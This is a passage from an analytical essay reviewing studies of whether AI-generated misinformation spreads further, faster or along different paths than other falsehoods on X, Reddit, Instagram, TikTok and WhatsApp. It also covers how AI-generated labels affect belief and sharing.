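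The labels also depend on users, because both studies identify AI-generated media mainly through the text of the note. If a user writes a note explaining that an event never happened but doesn't realise that a model made the picture, the post may end up in the comparison group. Such errors usually make a real gap look smaller. The results also provide almost no evidence about falsehoods written by language models, because readers have little chance of recognising a short post as machine-written.

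### Samples that do not depend on flags

Studies that collect posts by subject avoid the problem of flags, but they mix true, false and openly fictional content. One such study provides the clearest result against an AI advantage. *The Meme Is the Message* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collected 239,526 Instagram images about the US presidential election from April to August 2024, used an OpenAI detection tool to identify the AI-generated ones, and controlled for the number of followers. AI-generated images had fewer likes and comments than other election images. Memes had more, by 0.25 to 0.35 standard deviations, and the disadvantage for AI-generated images shrank or reversed when they were also memes.

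This result may differ from those on X because the platforms differ, or because AI helps falsehoods but hurts political images in general, many of which nobody would mistake for a photograph. Chang and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations because they did not check whether the images made false claims. They also measured engagement rather than reach, and people may see an image without liking it. Still, their sample did not depend on user complaints, and in it the use of AI was, on its own, associated with less engagement.

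A similar sample exists for X. In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected 24.7 million election posts from July to September 2024 and classified about 12% of their images as AI-generated. They studied how common AI-generated images were and who posted them, not whether those images reached more people. But fact-checking a random selection of all the images, AI-generated or not, would allow a comparison that doesn't rely on flags.

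Evidence from elsewhere is limited. *When GenAI Meets Fake News* (2025) reports that Reddit image cascades labelled as both AI-generated and misinformation were exceptionally viral, although software assigned the labels. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined AI imagery in TikTok and Instagram search results in Spain, Germany and Poland, but did not compare it with other falsehoods.

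Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, an early study of WhatsApp groups in rural India, found very little AI-generated content among more than 2,000 viral items. This gives the numerator of the Virality Share formula, AI's share of viral items. To tell whether AI-generated content spreads badly, we also need the denominator, its share of everything people posted. If hardly anyone in those groups was posting AI-generated content, even a tiny share of viral items could be larger than its share of all posts.

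Fact-checkers have also begun to take random samples. For Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), they examined 500 posts per platform and country on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, from October 2025. Posts with more views were more likely to be selected, and one of the report's indicators covers AI-generated misinformation. This design doesn't rely on users to notice anything. But because the sample is weighted by views, it measures the share of views that go to AI-generated falsehoods, which combines the number of such posts with the audience for each. To separate the two, researchers would need a second sample that gave every post an equal chance of selection.

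The evidence is less limited by language than by platform. The first version of Drolsbach and Pröllochs' sample included posts in more than 60 languages, with about half in English and 12% in Japanese. But the estimates pool all the languages, so an advantage for AI-generated falsehoods in English could hide the lack of one in other languages.

### Controls that may be part of the effect

Although controls usually make a comparison fairer, controlling for topic and sentiment may remove part of the effect researchers want to measure. If a generative model lets somebody make a funnier or more cheerful falsehood, and people share it for that reason, AI has increased the falsehood's reach. In a regression that holds topic and sentiment constant, that increase will appear as an effect of topic and sentiment instead of AI.

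Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, compared each author's LinkedIn posts with one another, using a detector that scores text from 0 to 1 for signs of AI writing. A 0.1 rise in the score was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments. Ten features of the posts, mainly their greater length and lack of links, accounted for 92.4% of that association. With those features held constant, AI writing had almost no relationship with engagement.

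Controlling for length may hide some of AI's effect, because the LinkedIn posts were probably longer as a result of a model helping to write them. The LinkedIn data don't concern falsehoods, and the study design can't prove that AI caused the extra length, but the same problem arises on X.

Adding controls barely changes the gap in reposts on X, from 17% to 16%, but it reduces the gap in likes from 48% to 19% and the gap in views from 40% to 12%. Topic probably explains a good part of these reductions. Entertainment posts had about a third more likes than posts in the "other" category, and in the first version's sample, 30% of AI-generated falsehoods were about entertainment, compared with 17% of other falsehoods.

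Believability seems to matter less, and in an unexpected direction. Gemma rated 23% of AI-generated posts as having medium or high believability, compared with 39% of other posts. But posts of medium believability had 11% fewer reposts than posts of low believability. Being less believable therefore helped the AI-generated posts slightly, and holding believability constant narrows the repost gap by only about two percentage points.

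The raw figures also reflect differences between months and between authors' accounts that AI did not cause. The most useful estimate would therefore keep the controls for month and account but drop those for what the post says and how it looks. For views, that estimate would probably lie between 12% and 40%.

### The same claim without AI

To measure what AI adds to a false claim's reach, we need to know how far the same claim would have spread without it, and even a perfect comparison of different false posts would not show that. For example, someone who wants others to believe that a flood has destroyed a bridge could generate a picture, reuse a photograph of another flood, or just write the claim. The existing studies compare AI-generated posts with whatever other falsehoods users happened to flag, rather than comparing these three versions of the same claim.

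Controlling for topic narrows the difference only slightly, but the ten categories are so broad that a fake picture of a president's arrest and a misquoted budget figure both count as politics. If people tend to generate pictures for claims that are already dramatic, the measured effect of AI includes the effect of the drama.

Comparing the average size of cascades can also understate AI's contribution. Some falsehoods would not exist without a generative model, because no photograph could be miscaptioned to tell the same story. AI accounts for all the reposts of those falsehoods, not just the roughly 14% that a 16% advantage implies. The comparison misses this contribution because average size doesn't measure how many falsehoods there are.

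A better design would use rumours that appear in several forms. Vosoughi and colleagues grouped cascades by the claim they carried, and researchers could do the same with flagged posts. They could take a rumour that some accounts illustrated with an AI-generated image and others with an old photograph, then compare posts from accounts of similar size on the same day. The accounts would still differ in some ways, but the claim would be the same.

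### How much more infectious is that?

If the whole 16% repost gap is a true effect of AI, the increase needed in R, the average number of reposts that each post or repost directly causes, depends on its starting value. In the simple branching model, a post draws an average of R/(1 − R) reposts across the whole cascade. At R = 0.50 that is one repost, and raising it by 16%, to 1.16, requires R to rise by 7%, to 1.16/2.16, or about 0.54. At R = 0.900 the average is nine reposts, and raising it by 16%, to 10.44, requires R to rise by only 1.4%, to about 0.913.

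The flagged posts average about 1,400 reposts each, far more than this model would normally produce. The version with a separate average, R₀, for the original post's direct reposts fits better. If R is 0.5 for later reposts, an average of 1,387 reposts requires an R₀ of about 694. An AI-generated post could then gain its extra 16% if the original drew about 805 direct reposts, or if R for later reposts rose from 0.50 to 0.57. Both explanations fit the repost totals equally well.

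Other characteristics of a post matter more than whether a model made it. In the high-confidence version of the regression, posts with an image had 29% more reposts than posts without media, and posts with a video had 45% more, whether or not a model made them. In the 2018 Twitter data, false cascades were about five times the size of true ones. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that low-credibility accounts on X get about ten times as many interactions per post as high-credibility accounts with similar followings. That difference is much larger than the 16% gap, but it is between accounts rather than individual claims, so the comparison is rough.

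The extra reach of AI-generated posts is even smaller as a share of the reach of all false news. AI-generated posts made up 7.33% of the false posts that Drolsbach and Pröllochs studied. If they had averaged the same reposts and views as the other posts, total reposts in the sample would have been about 1% lower and total views 1% to 3% lower, depending on whether the gap in views is measured with or without controls.

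## Do AI-generated falsehoods spread faster or along different paths?

There is no good evidence that AI-generated falsehoods spread faster than others. The studies of reach compared each post's total views and reposts, and a larger total doesn't imply greater speed. Almost nobody has tracked the spread of AI-generated falsehoods hour by hour.

Speed and final size are easy to confuse. Suppose two posts each collect half of their eventual reposts in the first five hours, half of the remainder in the next five, and so on. One ends with 1,000 reposts and the other with 1,160, which is the 16% gap that Drolsbach and Pröllochs found. The larger post reaches 500 reposts after 4.1 hours and the smaller one after 5. The larger reaches 900 after 10.8 hours and the smaller after 16.6. A researcher who timed how long each took to reach 900 reposts would conclude that the larger post spread much faster,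 although both take five hours to collect half of their reposts.

Drolsbach and Pröllochs wrote in 2025 that there was little empirical evidence on how AI-generated misinformation actually spreads. That seems closer to the truth than the view in some papers that the question is settled. *AI-Generated Content in Cross-Domain Applications*, a survey from the same year, asserts that controlled experiments have confirmed that synthetic articles and deepfakes can spread more rapidly than equivalent human-made material, because fluent text and realistic images raise click-through and sharing rates. But a higher sharing rate mainly makes a cascade larger, and the survey supports its claim with no half-life or other measure of time.

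### The Reddit study

The most direct claim about speed comes from *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, by Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil, which concludes that AI-enhanced misinformation "spreads faster and further". They examined 5,660 posts from five Reddit communities, including r/politics, r/conspiracy and r/deepfakes, and grouped them into 1,804 cascades. They used software to label titles as misinformation and images as AI-generated. Cascades with both labels had about ten times as many posts as those labelled only as misinformation.

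| Average per cascade | Neither label | AI only | Misinformation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 2.32 | 5.13 | 2.58 | 26.96 |
| Depth | 1.32 | 4.13 | 1.58 | 25.96 |
| Structural virality | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 7.14 |
| Hours to first repost | 126 | 352 | 2,370 | 1,388 |
| "Peak repost speed" (hours) | 3,533 | 944 | 2,473 | 174 |
| Lifespan (hours) | 1,182 | 2,023 | 2,198 | 13,848 |

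Chauhan and colleagues grouped posts together if they used the same image address, if Reddit recorded one as a crosspost of the other, or if they looked similar and came from the same author. These groups therefore differ from the repost trees that researchers study on Twitter. Someone who posted a series of similar AI images could produce a large "cascade" that nobody else had shared.

The cascades with both labels lasted 19 months on average, with about one new post every three weeks. They appeared in an average of only 1.1 of the five communities. This looks more like people repeatedly posting similar images in one place than a falsehood spreading quickly across Reddit.

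The depths are no more informative, because when Reddit recorded no parent for a post, the researchers attached it to the previous post in time. This rule turns any set of such posts into a chain, regardless of how the posters found the image. DeVerna and colleagues found that inferred depth and structural virality both rise as a method gives more weight to recent posts, and the rule used for Reddit gives all the weight to the most recent one.

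In every column of the table, the average depth is exactly the average size minus one. That is the greatest depth a tree can have, so depth adds nothing to what size already shows. The researchers may have just counted the links between posts and reported that number as depth, because the paper's other figures imply a smaller depth. In cascades with both labels, the post with the most direct reposts had 1.07 of them on average, so some of those cascades must have branched, and a tree that branches is always shallower than its size minus one.

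The labelling could partly explain the size difference. The paper gives no rule for labelling a whole cascade. If one labelled post was enough to label the cascade, longer cascades had more chances to get both labels. Suppose every post independently has a 10% chance of getting each label. A cascade of two posts would then get both labels 3.6% of the time, and a cascade of 27 posts would get both 89% of the time. Cascades with both labels would be much longer than the rest even though neither label had any effect on spread.

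The real bias is probably smaller than in this example, because posts with an identical image should get the same image label. But the posts' titles can differ, and so can the similar images that the researchers merged. The same problem affects their prediction models. The number of labelled posts in a cascade was by far the strongest predictor of its virality, but a cascade must have at least 20 posts to contain 20 labelled ones.

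Cascades labelled as both AI-generated and misinformation took an average of 58 days to get their first repost, compared with 99 days for those labelled only as misinformation and five days for those with neither label. AI-generated misinformation was therefore reposted sooner on average than other misinformation, which is the comparison that matters most here. However, the paper doesn't report how many cascades each group contained, and a few images that resurfaced after years could produce any of these averages.

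The claim that the cascades with both labels were fastest depends on the row for peak speed. The paper describes their figure in that row, 174 hours, as the average time they took to reach their fastest reposting. But their first repost came after 1,388 hours on average, and a cascade can't peak before anyone has reposted it. Either the two averages cover different cascades or the row measures something else. If it measures the shortest gap between two posts, long cascades again have an advantage because they have more gaps.

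The study's other measure of speed, for single posts, divides upvotes plus comments by the post's age in hours (plus one, to avoid dividing by zero). The paper describes it as capturing an early burst of attention. But the researchers used each post's age when they collected it, which averaged more than three and a half years. A post that got all its upvotes in one afternoon would score the same as one that gathered the same number steadily over that time. On this measure, misinformation with AI images scored less than half as much as other misinformation, and it received 35% fewer upvotes. The results for single posts therefore point in the opposite direction from those for cascades.

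Finally, many of the labels are probably wrong. The title classifier agreed with human reviewers on about 80 of 100 titles, and the image classifier was right on 91% of 109 test images. Even 91% accuracy can be too low when AI images are rare. If 50 of every 1,000 images were AI-generated and the classifier mislabelled 9% of each kind, it would correctly label about 46 AI images but also label about 86 real ones as AI-generated, so only about a third of the images with that label would be AI-generated.

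The posts' ages add to this concern. Posts with both labels were 1,332 days old on average, so if the researchers collected them in 2025, a typical one dates from 2021 or early 2022, before most people could use image generators. Some may be early deepfakes, because one of the communities is devoted to them. Others are probably ordinary images that the classifier mislabeled.

### More likes, fewer replies and reposts

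There is better evidence that people react differently to AI-generated falsehoods, which could affect the path they take. Chrysidis and colleagues compared reposts and replies, which they call active engagement, with likes, which they call passive. For each post in CONVEX, they calculated an engagement index:

E = z(reposts) + z(replies) − 2 × z(likes)

Each z is how many standard deviations a post's count is above or below that month's average, after a log transformation that keeps a few huge posts from dominating. The index measures the mix of reactions, not their total, so a post one standard deviation above average on all three counts scores 0. A post scores −2 if only its likes are that far above average, and 2 if only its reposts and replies are.

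AI-generated images and videos had lower median scores than miscaptioned ones. They also drew more likes relative to replies and reposts than other posts did. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that people often argue over miscaptioned media but tend to like an AI-generated post and move on.

The index can't show whether the difference comes from reposts, replies or both, and only reposts are part of a cascade. Based on the averages in Drolsbach and Pröllochs' data, AI-generated posts had 8.8 likes per repost and other false posts had 7.0, which suggests that reposts play some part. But after controls, that gap shrinks from about 26% to about 3%, so it may have more to do with topics such as entertainment than with AI.

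If the difference is real, its effect depends on how the platform chooses what to show. Likes don't extend a post's reach in a feed that contains only posts and reposts from followed accounts, but they can help it reach strangers in a feed ranked by engagement. In a ranked feed, an AI-generated falsehood could reach a large audience mostly through recommendations, with few reposts and short repost chains.

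But ranking could also work against AI-generated posts, because platforms give some reactions more weight than others. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* discusses weights in a file that Twitter released in 2023. A like counted as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that got an answer from the original author as 75.

As a rough illustration, a miscaptioned post with 100 reposts, 700 likes and 50 replies would score 100 + 350 + 1,350, or 1,800, under those weights. An AI-generated post with 100 reposts, 900 likes and 30 replies would score 100 + 450 + 810, or 1,360. Its 200 extra likes would add 100 points, but having 20 fewer replies would remove 540. A feed using those weights would therefore favour the falsehood that drew more replies.

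Outsiders may soon be able to check this with X's current ranking weights. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* describes an August 2026 release that includes X's core ranking code and the weights it gives to different signals. X's Keith Coleman said that people outside the company could run parts of the system. If the released code matches what X uses, researchers could give it posts with different mixes of reactions and compare their rankings.

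### Timing on other platforms

AI-generated posts on X in CONVEX got their first proposed note about two hours later than miscaptioned ones. This is at most weak evidence that AI-generated falsehoods don't spread faster. If they reached people sooner, someone should also have noticed them sooner, other things being equal, but a convincing fake could spread quickly while fooling everyone who might have written a note.

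Evidence from short-video platforms would be especially valuable. In Science Feedback's second European sample, AI-generated misinformation had about 34 million views, 69% of them on TikTok, but these totals don't show when the views occurred. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found much less AI imagery in Instagram's search results than in TikTok's, and suggests that Instagram may catch up later because many trends start on TikTok. That would be a path between platforms, but comparing search results can't show a falsehood moving from one to the other.

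Even without a repost tree, researchers can record a video's view count repeatedly and use it to calculate the video's half-life. *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* (2026) took a similar approach with 1,703 YouTube videos, whose daily growth rate fell by 94% between their first ten days and day 60. The study didn't concern AI or falsehoods, and daily counts would miss most of what happens to a post that peaks within hours. But the same method would work for false videos on TikTok if researchers recorded views every ten minutes.

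Existing time series on AI content measure how common it is, not how fast it spreads. *Synthetic Politics* (2025), for example, found that an average of 12.25% of the images posted each day in a collection of election posts on X were AI-generated. That percentage could be the same whether each image spread in an hour or in a week.

Spread is even harder to trace on messaging apps, although WhatsApp provides some information about paths by tagging a message "forwarded many times" when it is at least five forwards from its original sender. Nemani and Garimella, in *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, analysed messages that 3,127 people in Uttar Pradesh donated from 4,818 groups in 2024. About 56,000 of the 5.5 million messages, or 1%, had the tag.

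The tag gives a minimum depth without guesses about who saw what, which X's public data don't. It doesn't show how many people received the message or how long the five forwards took. If the same false image appeared in several of the donated groups, researchers could at least compare the dates, but they would need many AI-generated examples, and Garimella's earlier study found very few even among viral items.

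### How to settle the question

A decisive test of speed could start from the same design as a test of reach, comparing AI-generated posts with miscaptioned ones that make the same claim and come from similar accounts. Researchers would need to search for the claim soon after it appeared, rather than wait for users to flag posts. Experts, rather than a single classifier, would decide which images were AI-generated.

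The two posts in each pair should also use the same medium and appear at a similar time of day. Comparisons within one account, like those Wu and colleagues made on LinkedIn, would be best, because they rule out the possibility that people who use AI have more active audiences. Few people will post the same falsehood in both forms, so most pairs would have to come from different accounts that have similar numbers of followers and usually get similar numbers of reposts.

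The researchers would record each post's views and reposts every few minutes on the first day and less often for the rest of the week. They would then compare the posts' one-week half-lives and how long each post took to reach fixed numbers of views. Slaughter and colleagues have already tracked repost cascades on X as they grew and adjusted measures of the cascades' shape for their size, so outsiders who can get the data could do much of this.

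The analysis should include one comparison of all pairs and another restricted to posts that ended at about the same size. Matching on final size prevents a post with 1,160 reposts from looking faster than one with 1,000 merely because it is larger. But AI may also change final size. If it helps a weak claim spread as far as a strong one, matching will pair weak AI-generated posts with strong miscaptioned ones. Comparing all pairs avoids that problem and shows AI's overall effect, while the matched comparison shows whether posts of equal size spread at different speeds.

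The sample could be fairly small. If the ratio of half-lives within pairs varied widely, with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of three, about 285 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in half-life. Drolsbach and Pröllochs had roughly 6,000 AI-generated posts, so the hard part would be finding suitable posts to pair with them and recording their spread early enough.

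Differences in path would be harder to test, because public data don't show how each viewer came across a post. X would have to disclose how many views came from the original author's followers, from reposts and from recommendations. DeVerna and colleagues describe a partial precedent, a collaboration in which researchers used Meta's internal data to reconstruct about a billion Facebook resharing trees. The data recorded whose share button each person had clicked, but those records omit everyone who saw a post and didn't share it.

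## Why would people share AI-generated falsehoods more, or less?

People say they are about as willing to share a false statement written by a model as one written by a person. In *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024) asked 988 Americans to judge 20 false statements about COVID-19. Ten came from fact-checking sites and earlier research. GPT-4 wrote the other ten after the researchers asked it for incorrect statements about the disease. Participants did not know that all the statements were false or that a model had written half of them.

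Participants rated 49.6% of the human-written statements as accurate, compared with 36.3% of GPT-4's. But they said they would share 11.6% of the human-written statements and 11.9% of GPT-4's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If GPT-4's statements had the same 16% advantage that AI-generated posts have in reposts on X, participants would have said they would share about 13.4% of them. With 17,676 answers, the researchers would probably have detected a difference that large.

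The comparison put GPT-4 at a disadvantage, though. Fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that are already spreading, so the human-written statements had in effect been selected for popularity, while GPT-4's were first attempts. A propagandist could generate hundreds and keep the best. There were also only ten statements of each kind, so one or two unusual ones could shift either average.

A much larger experiment produced a similar result. Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, showed people in 27 European countries eight headlines about the war in Ukraine. A model had written four of them, and half of the eight were false. About as many people believed the AI-written headlines as the human-written ones, and about as many would share them. Politis' *Can You Trust What You See Online* reports 27,000 participants. That makes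 the averages for these eight headlines very precise, but probably only two of the AI-written headlines were false, a small basis for conclusions about AI-written news in general.

Findings on belief vary more between studies than findings on willingness to share. Participants in the European experiment believed slightly more of the AI-written headlines, true and false combined, than of the human-written ones. Jære's *Artificial intelligence makes fake news more credible* describes Norwegian research in which people often found AI-written fake news more credible too. A model's polished prose may therefore help a falsehood seem true, but there is little evidence that it makes people more willing to share it. Tailored text could have a different effect, but neither sharing experiment tested it because the researchers chose the statements in advance.

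### What people say and what they do

People say they would share far more than they actually do. Participants in Bashardoust and colleagues' experiment said they would share about 12% of the false statements. On X, only about 0.06% of views of flagged AI-generated posts lead to a repost, a rate roughly 200 times lower. X counts a view even if the person scrolls straight past, while survey participants have to consider each item, and answering "yes" commits them to nothing.

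Surveys can still be useful for comparing two kinds of falsehood if people exaggerate their willingness to share both equally. After controls, AI-generated posts on X get about 3% more reposts per view than other falsehoods, and stated willingness to share GPT-4's statements was also 3% higher. The match is surprisingly close, but this is partly luck, since the survey used short statements and the posts on X mostly had images and video. Still, both results suggest that once someone is looking at a falsehood, its AI origin hardly affects whether they share it.

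Surveys can't test why more people see AI-generated posts, because the researchers decide what participants see. A striking picture might make people stop scrolling or press "like", and a ranked feed could then show it to more people even if each viewer is no more likely to repost it.

### Entertainment, tone and pictures

The content of AI-generated falsehoods offers some clues about why they get more attention. Drolsbach and Pröllochs used Gemma 3 to label each post's topic, tone, believability and potential for harm.

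| Share of posts | AI-generated | Other |
|---|---|---|
| About entertainment | 18.73% | 9.89% |
| About politics | 38.78% | 46.94% |
| About health | 3.80% | 11.22% |
| Positive tone | 12.37% | 10.07% |
| Negative tone | 60.56% | 72.25% |
| With an image | 54.17% | 43.10% |
| With a video | 33.10% | 26.48% |
| Low believability | 76.83% | 61.50% |
| Low harmfulness | 38.13% | 27.61% |

AI-generated falsehoods were almost twice as likely to be about entertainment. In the regressions, entertainment posts had more likes and views than posts in the "other" category, but not clearly more reposts. Entertainment can therefore help explain why AI-generated falsehoods get more likes and views, but it does little to explain why people repost them.

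Tone seems to slightly reduce how often people repost AI-generated posts. Negative posts had 26.5% more reposts than neutral ones, and positive posts had about 14% more. AI-generated posts are slightly more likely to be positive but much less likely to be negative. Based on the proportions in the table, we would expect these differences to give AI-generated posts about 2% fewer reposts. Pröllochs and colleagues linked positive wording to larger false cascades, but they measured the wording of replies, not of the posts themselves.

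Pictures are a better explanation. Images and video both draw considerably more reposts than text alone, and AI-generated falsehoods include more of them, so the same calculation predicts about 5% more reposts for them. The 16% gap that remains after controls comes on top of this, because the regression compares posts with the same type of media. (The difference in format may look larger than it is, since users can recognise an AI-generated picture more easily than AI-written text.)

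Images were also associated with fewer views, so their advantage in reposts does not come from X showing them to more people. People may repost them more because a picture looks like proof. *No easy fix to countering AI generated visual disinformation* notes that false images usually serve as evidence for a claim in the text with them. *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that adding an image raised sharing by 14.5% for false news and 5.3% for true news, but the test subjects were AI models, so this is weak evidence about people.

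None of these measurements captures how striking or novel a picture is, so the remaining gap could still be due to people sharing what surprises them. Vosoughi and colleagues favoured that explanation for false news in general. Researchers could test it by asking people to rate AI-generated and miscaptioned images for surprise, without telling them which are which, and checking whether the ratings account for the gap.

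### Why less believable posts travel further

Gemma rated 77% of the AI-generated posts low in believability. Posts with that rating got more likes, views and reposts than posts rated medium, which seems odd if people share news to inform one another.

The researchers told Gemma that users had flagged every post as misleading, which may have lowered its believability ratings. Three people who compared pairs of posts mostly agreed with Gemma about which was more believable, so the ranking is probably sound. But the 77% figure is not the proportion of readers who disbelieved AI-generated posts.

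Uneven flagging could also create the pattern. An absurd picture seems unlikely to fool anyone, so few people bother to correct it until millions have seen it, while a plausible lie about a vaccine may get a note much sooner.

Still, part of the pattern is probably real, because what makes a claim hard to believe can also make it worth passing on. A picture of the Pope in a nightclub, for example, is harder to believe than one of him in church, but it is also more interesting. Among Bashardoust and colleagues' participants, judging a statement accurate was only weakly related to being willing to share it. The correlation was 0.16, which means that differences in one accounted for less than 3% of the variation in the other.

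If the harm of a falsehood comes from people believing it, the harm depends on the number of views multiplied by the share of viewers who believe it, so a larger audience doesn't necessarily mean more harm. AI-generated posts on X averaged 2.8 million views, and other falsehoods averaged 2.0 million. Purely as an illustration, if viewers believed them at the rates in the COVID-19 experiment, 36.3% and 49.6% respectively, each kind of post would fool people in about a million views. If AI-generated posts got only 12% more views, which is the gap that remains after controls, they would fool about 18% fewer people than other falsehoods.

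However, a post can mislead its audience even if the person who shared it doesn't believe it. Someone may repost a fake picture as a joke to followers who take it for news. In these data, AI-generated falsehoods include more trivial material, but Gemma rated about 5% of them as highly harmful, the same proportion as for other falsehoods.

### What an "AI-generated" label changes

If people share AI-generated images mainly because they think the images are authentic, labeling them as AI-generated should reduce sharing. Platforms apply these labels inconsistently, but several experiments have tested how the labels affect readers.

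Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans one social media post each, with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 44th. The label lowered how likely people said they were to share the post by only 0.04 standard deviations, and by 0.07 in the second experiment. Neither drop in sharing is distinguishable from zero, although the margins of error are wide enough to include a drop as large as the one in belief.

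In the first experiment, labels that called the image "manipulated" or said that fact-checkers had reviewed it did reduce people's intention to share it. A reader who learns that AI made a picture can still find it funny or think it makes a fair point, but may be embarrassed to share it if the label challenges its claim.

Other experiments on sharing have had mixed results. *It Works When It Works* found no change in people's intentions to engage with labelled political images, and *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* found no direct change in their intentions to share labelled videos. But *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found, in two experiments with 11,044 people, that labels made participants less willing to share political posts. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) also cites two recent studies in which engagement with labelled content fell. An "AI-generated"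 label therefore probably reduces sharing modestly or not at all, though most of the evidence is about what people say they would do.

In the experiments with 11,044 people, labels reduced belief and willingness to share even when the claim was true. Lin and Zhang had 433 people read posts about science and found that disclosing the use of AI made correct posts less credible and false ones more credible.

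*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested how labeling AI-generated images affects which claims people believe. In April 2025, 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union each judged 24 posts that combined true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. For false claims with AI-generated images, labels raised the chance of a correct judgment only from 82.1% to 84.9%. They also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI-generated images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. Participants seem to have taken the label as a sign that the claim was false, and its absence as a sign that the claim was true.

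The researchers measured how well people could distinguish true claims from false ones with a sensitivity score:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The score is z(H) − z(F), where H is the proportion of true claims a person believes, F is the proportion of false claims they believe, and z converts each proportion into a position on the normal curve. Someone who believes both equally often scores 0. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. If people believed 25% of false claims in both cases, they would believe 42% of true claims without labels and 40% with them. People were therefore slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones when they saw labels, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

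Labels' effect on unlabelled posts could matter more than their effect on labelled ones, because there are so many more unlabelled posts. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with AI-generated images. When some images were labelled "AI-generated", people rated those images 0.27 standard deviations lower for authenticity. Seeing labels of either kind tested ("AI-generated" or "misleading") raised the ratings of unlabelled images by 0.06.

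About seven in every 100 flagged falsehoods on X are AI-generated. If X labelled all seven and the same effects applied, belief in them would fall by a total of 7 × 0.27, or 1.9, while belief in the other 93 would rise by a total of 93 × 0.06, or 5.6, so people would believe false posts more overall. The rise would probably be smaller in practice, because a quarter of the posts in the experiment had labels, many more than in a normal feed. Most of the rise in the experiment also came from authentic news photographs rather than miscaptioned ones. But the result is a reason to doubt that labelling AI-generated media reduces belief in false news as a whole.

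### Do people just share what suits them?

A more general argument is that AI adds little because demand limits the spread of false news, and better tools for producing it don't change what people want. On this view, people share claims that fit their views regardless of quality, so if partisans will share a crude forgery, a perfect one would spread hardly any further.

*Information battleground* provides some support. Participants read false stories about the European Union, Russia or Tanzania and rated their belief and their intention to share on scales from 0 to 1. They believed the stories about Tanzania most but were least willing to share them, presumably because few of them had strong feelings about Tanzania. Average belief was 0.44 for Tanzania and 0.42 for Russia, while average intention to share was 0.28 for Tanzania and 0.34 for Russia. Drolsbach and Pröllochs also found that people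 who posted AI-generated falsehoods were slightly more partisan than other authors, although they could measure this for only about a third of the posts.

One reply is that partisans can share only what exists, and some claims have no real photograph that could be miscaptioned to support them. AI would then increase sharing by supplying pictures for those claims, even if it didn't change anyone's standards for what to share.

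Another reply is that many people have no firm views to defend. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. The messages moved their opinions by almost ten percentage points on average, and telling them that AI wrote the messages changed neither this effect nor their willingness to share. The messages were policy arguments, not falsehoods, and the experiment did not compare them with human-written ones. But it shows that AI-written text can change people's opinions, at least where loyalties are weak.

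The argument from demand is more convincing about people's decisions to share a falsehood than about which falsehoods exist to be shared. Both the surveys and the repost rates on X show little difference in sharing. But an experiment that gives everyone a ready-made falsehood can't measure how many people would otherwise have found nothing to post.

### Payment for engagement

Some people may post AI-generated falsehoods for money. X began sharing advertising revenue with popular accounts in 2023, and in late 2024 it started to base payments on engagement from its paying subscribers. A post can earn money this way even if nobody believes it, because a reply that calls the picture a fake is still engagement. *Drowning in AI Slop* points out that honestly labeling the picture as AI-generated could lower the poster's earnings if it reduced engagement.

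Payment motivates the people who write posts, but not those who repost them, so it can't directly explain a higher repost rate. It could raise the rate indirectly by encouraging writers to choose whatever provokes the most reactions. The large share of entertaining and barely believable posts is consistent with this, but also with people posting for fun.

There is little sign that paid accounts dominate. Accounts that posted AI-generated falsehoods had an average of 1.44 such posts in the sample, compared with 2.43 for accounts that posted other falsehoods. They had also posted less overall. People running a business might be expected to post many falsehoods. This is weak evidence, because AI-generated posts are rarer and the sample omits any that nobody flagged.

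Payment probably matters most when fakes are cheap to make. Suppose a platform pays $10 per million views. If a convincing fake costs $20 to make by hand, it needs two million views to break even. If a model can make one for ten cents, it needs only 10,000. People would then have a reason to post many fakes they expect few people to see, which would increase the number of AI-generated falsehoods but lower their average reach.

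## Does AI matter more through volume and automated accounts?

AI probably adds more to the spread of false news by increasing the number of falsehoods than by making each one travel further. Suppose someone generates a fake picture instead of miscaptioning an old photograph that would have drawn 100 reposts. If AI caused the 16% advantage that Drolsbach and Pröllochs found on X, the fake draws 116 reposts, and AI has added 16. But if nobody would have posted the falsehood without AI, AI has added all 116. Seven fakes that replace photographs add 112 reposts in total, slightly fewer than one new falsehood. The number of falsehoods therefore matters more than how far each one travels if more than about one in eight AI-generated falsehoods would not exist without AI.

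Nobody has measured that proportion, but it seems likely to be at least one in eight. If no real photograph fit the story, some people would probably not have bothered to make the claim in words alone.

### How common are AI-generated falsehoods?

Fact-checkers now deal with AI content routinely. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), it made up nearly a quarter of what the British fact-checking charity was checking by October 2026. It was much less prominent during the 2024 general election, when Press Gazette reported that Full Fact's editor had found it less of a problem than expected. Full Fact suspected AI involvement in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 of those it published in October 2025, according to its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025).

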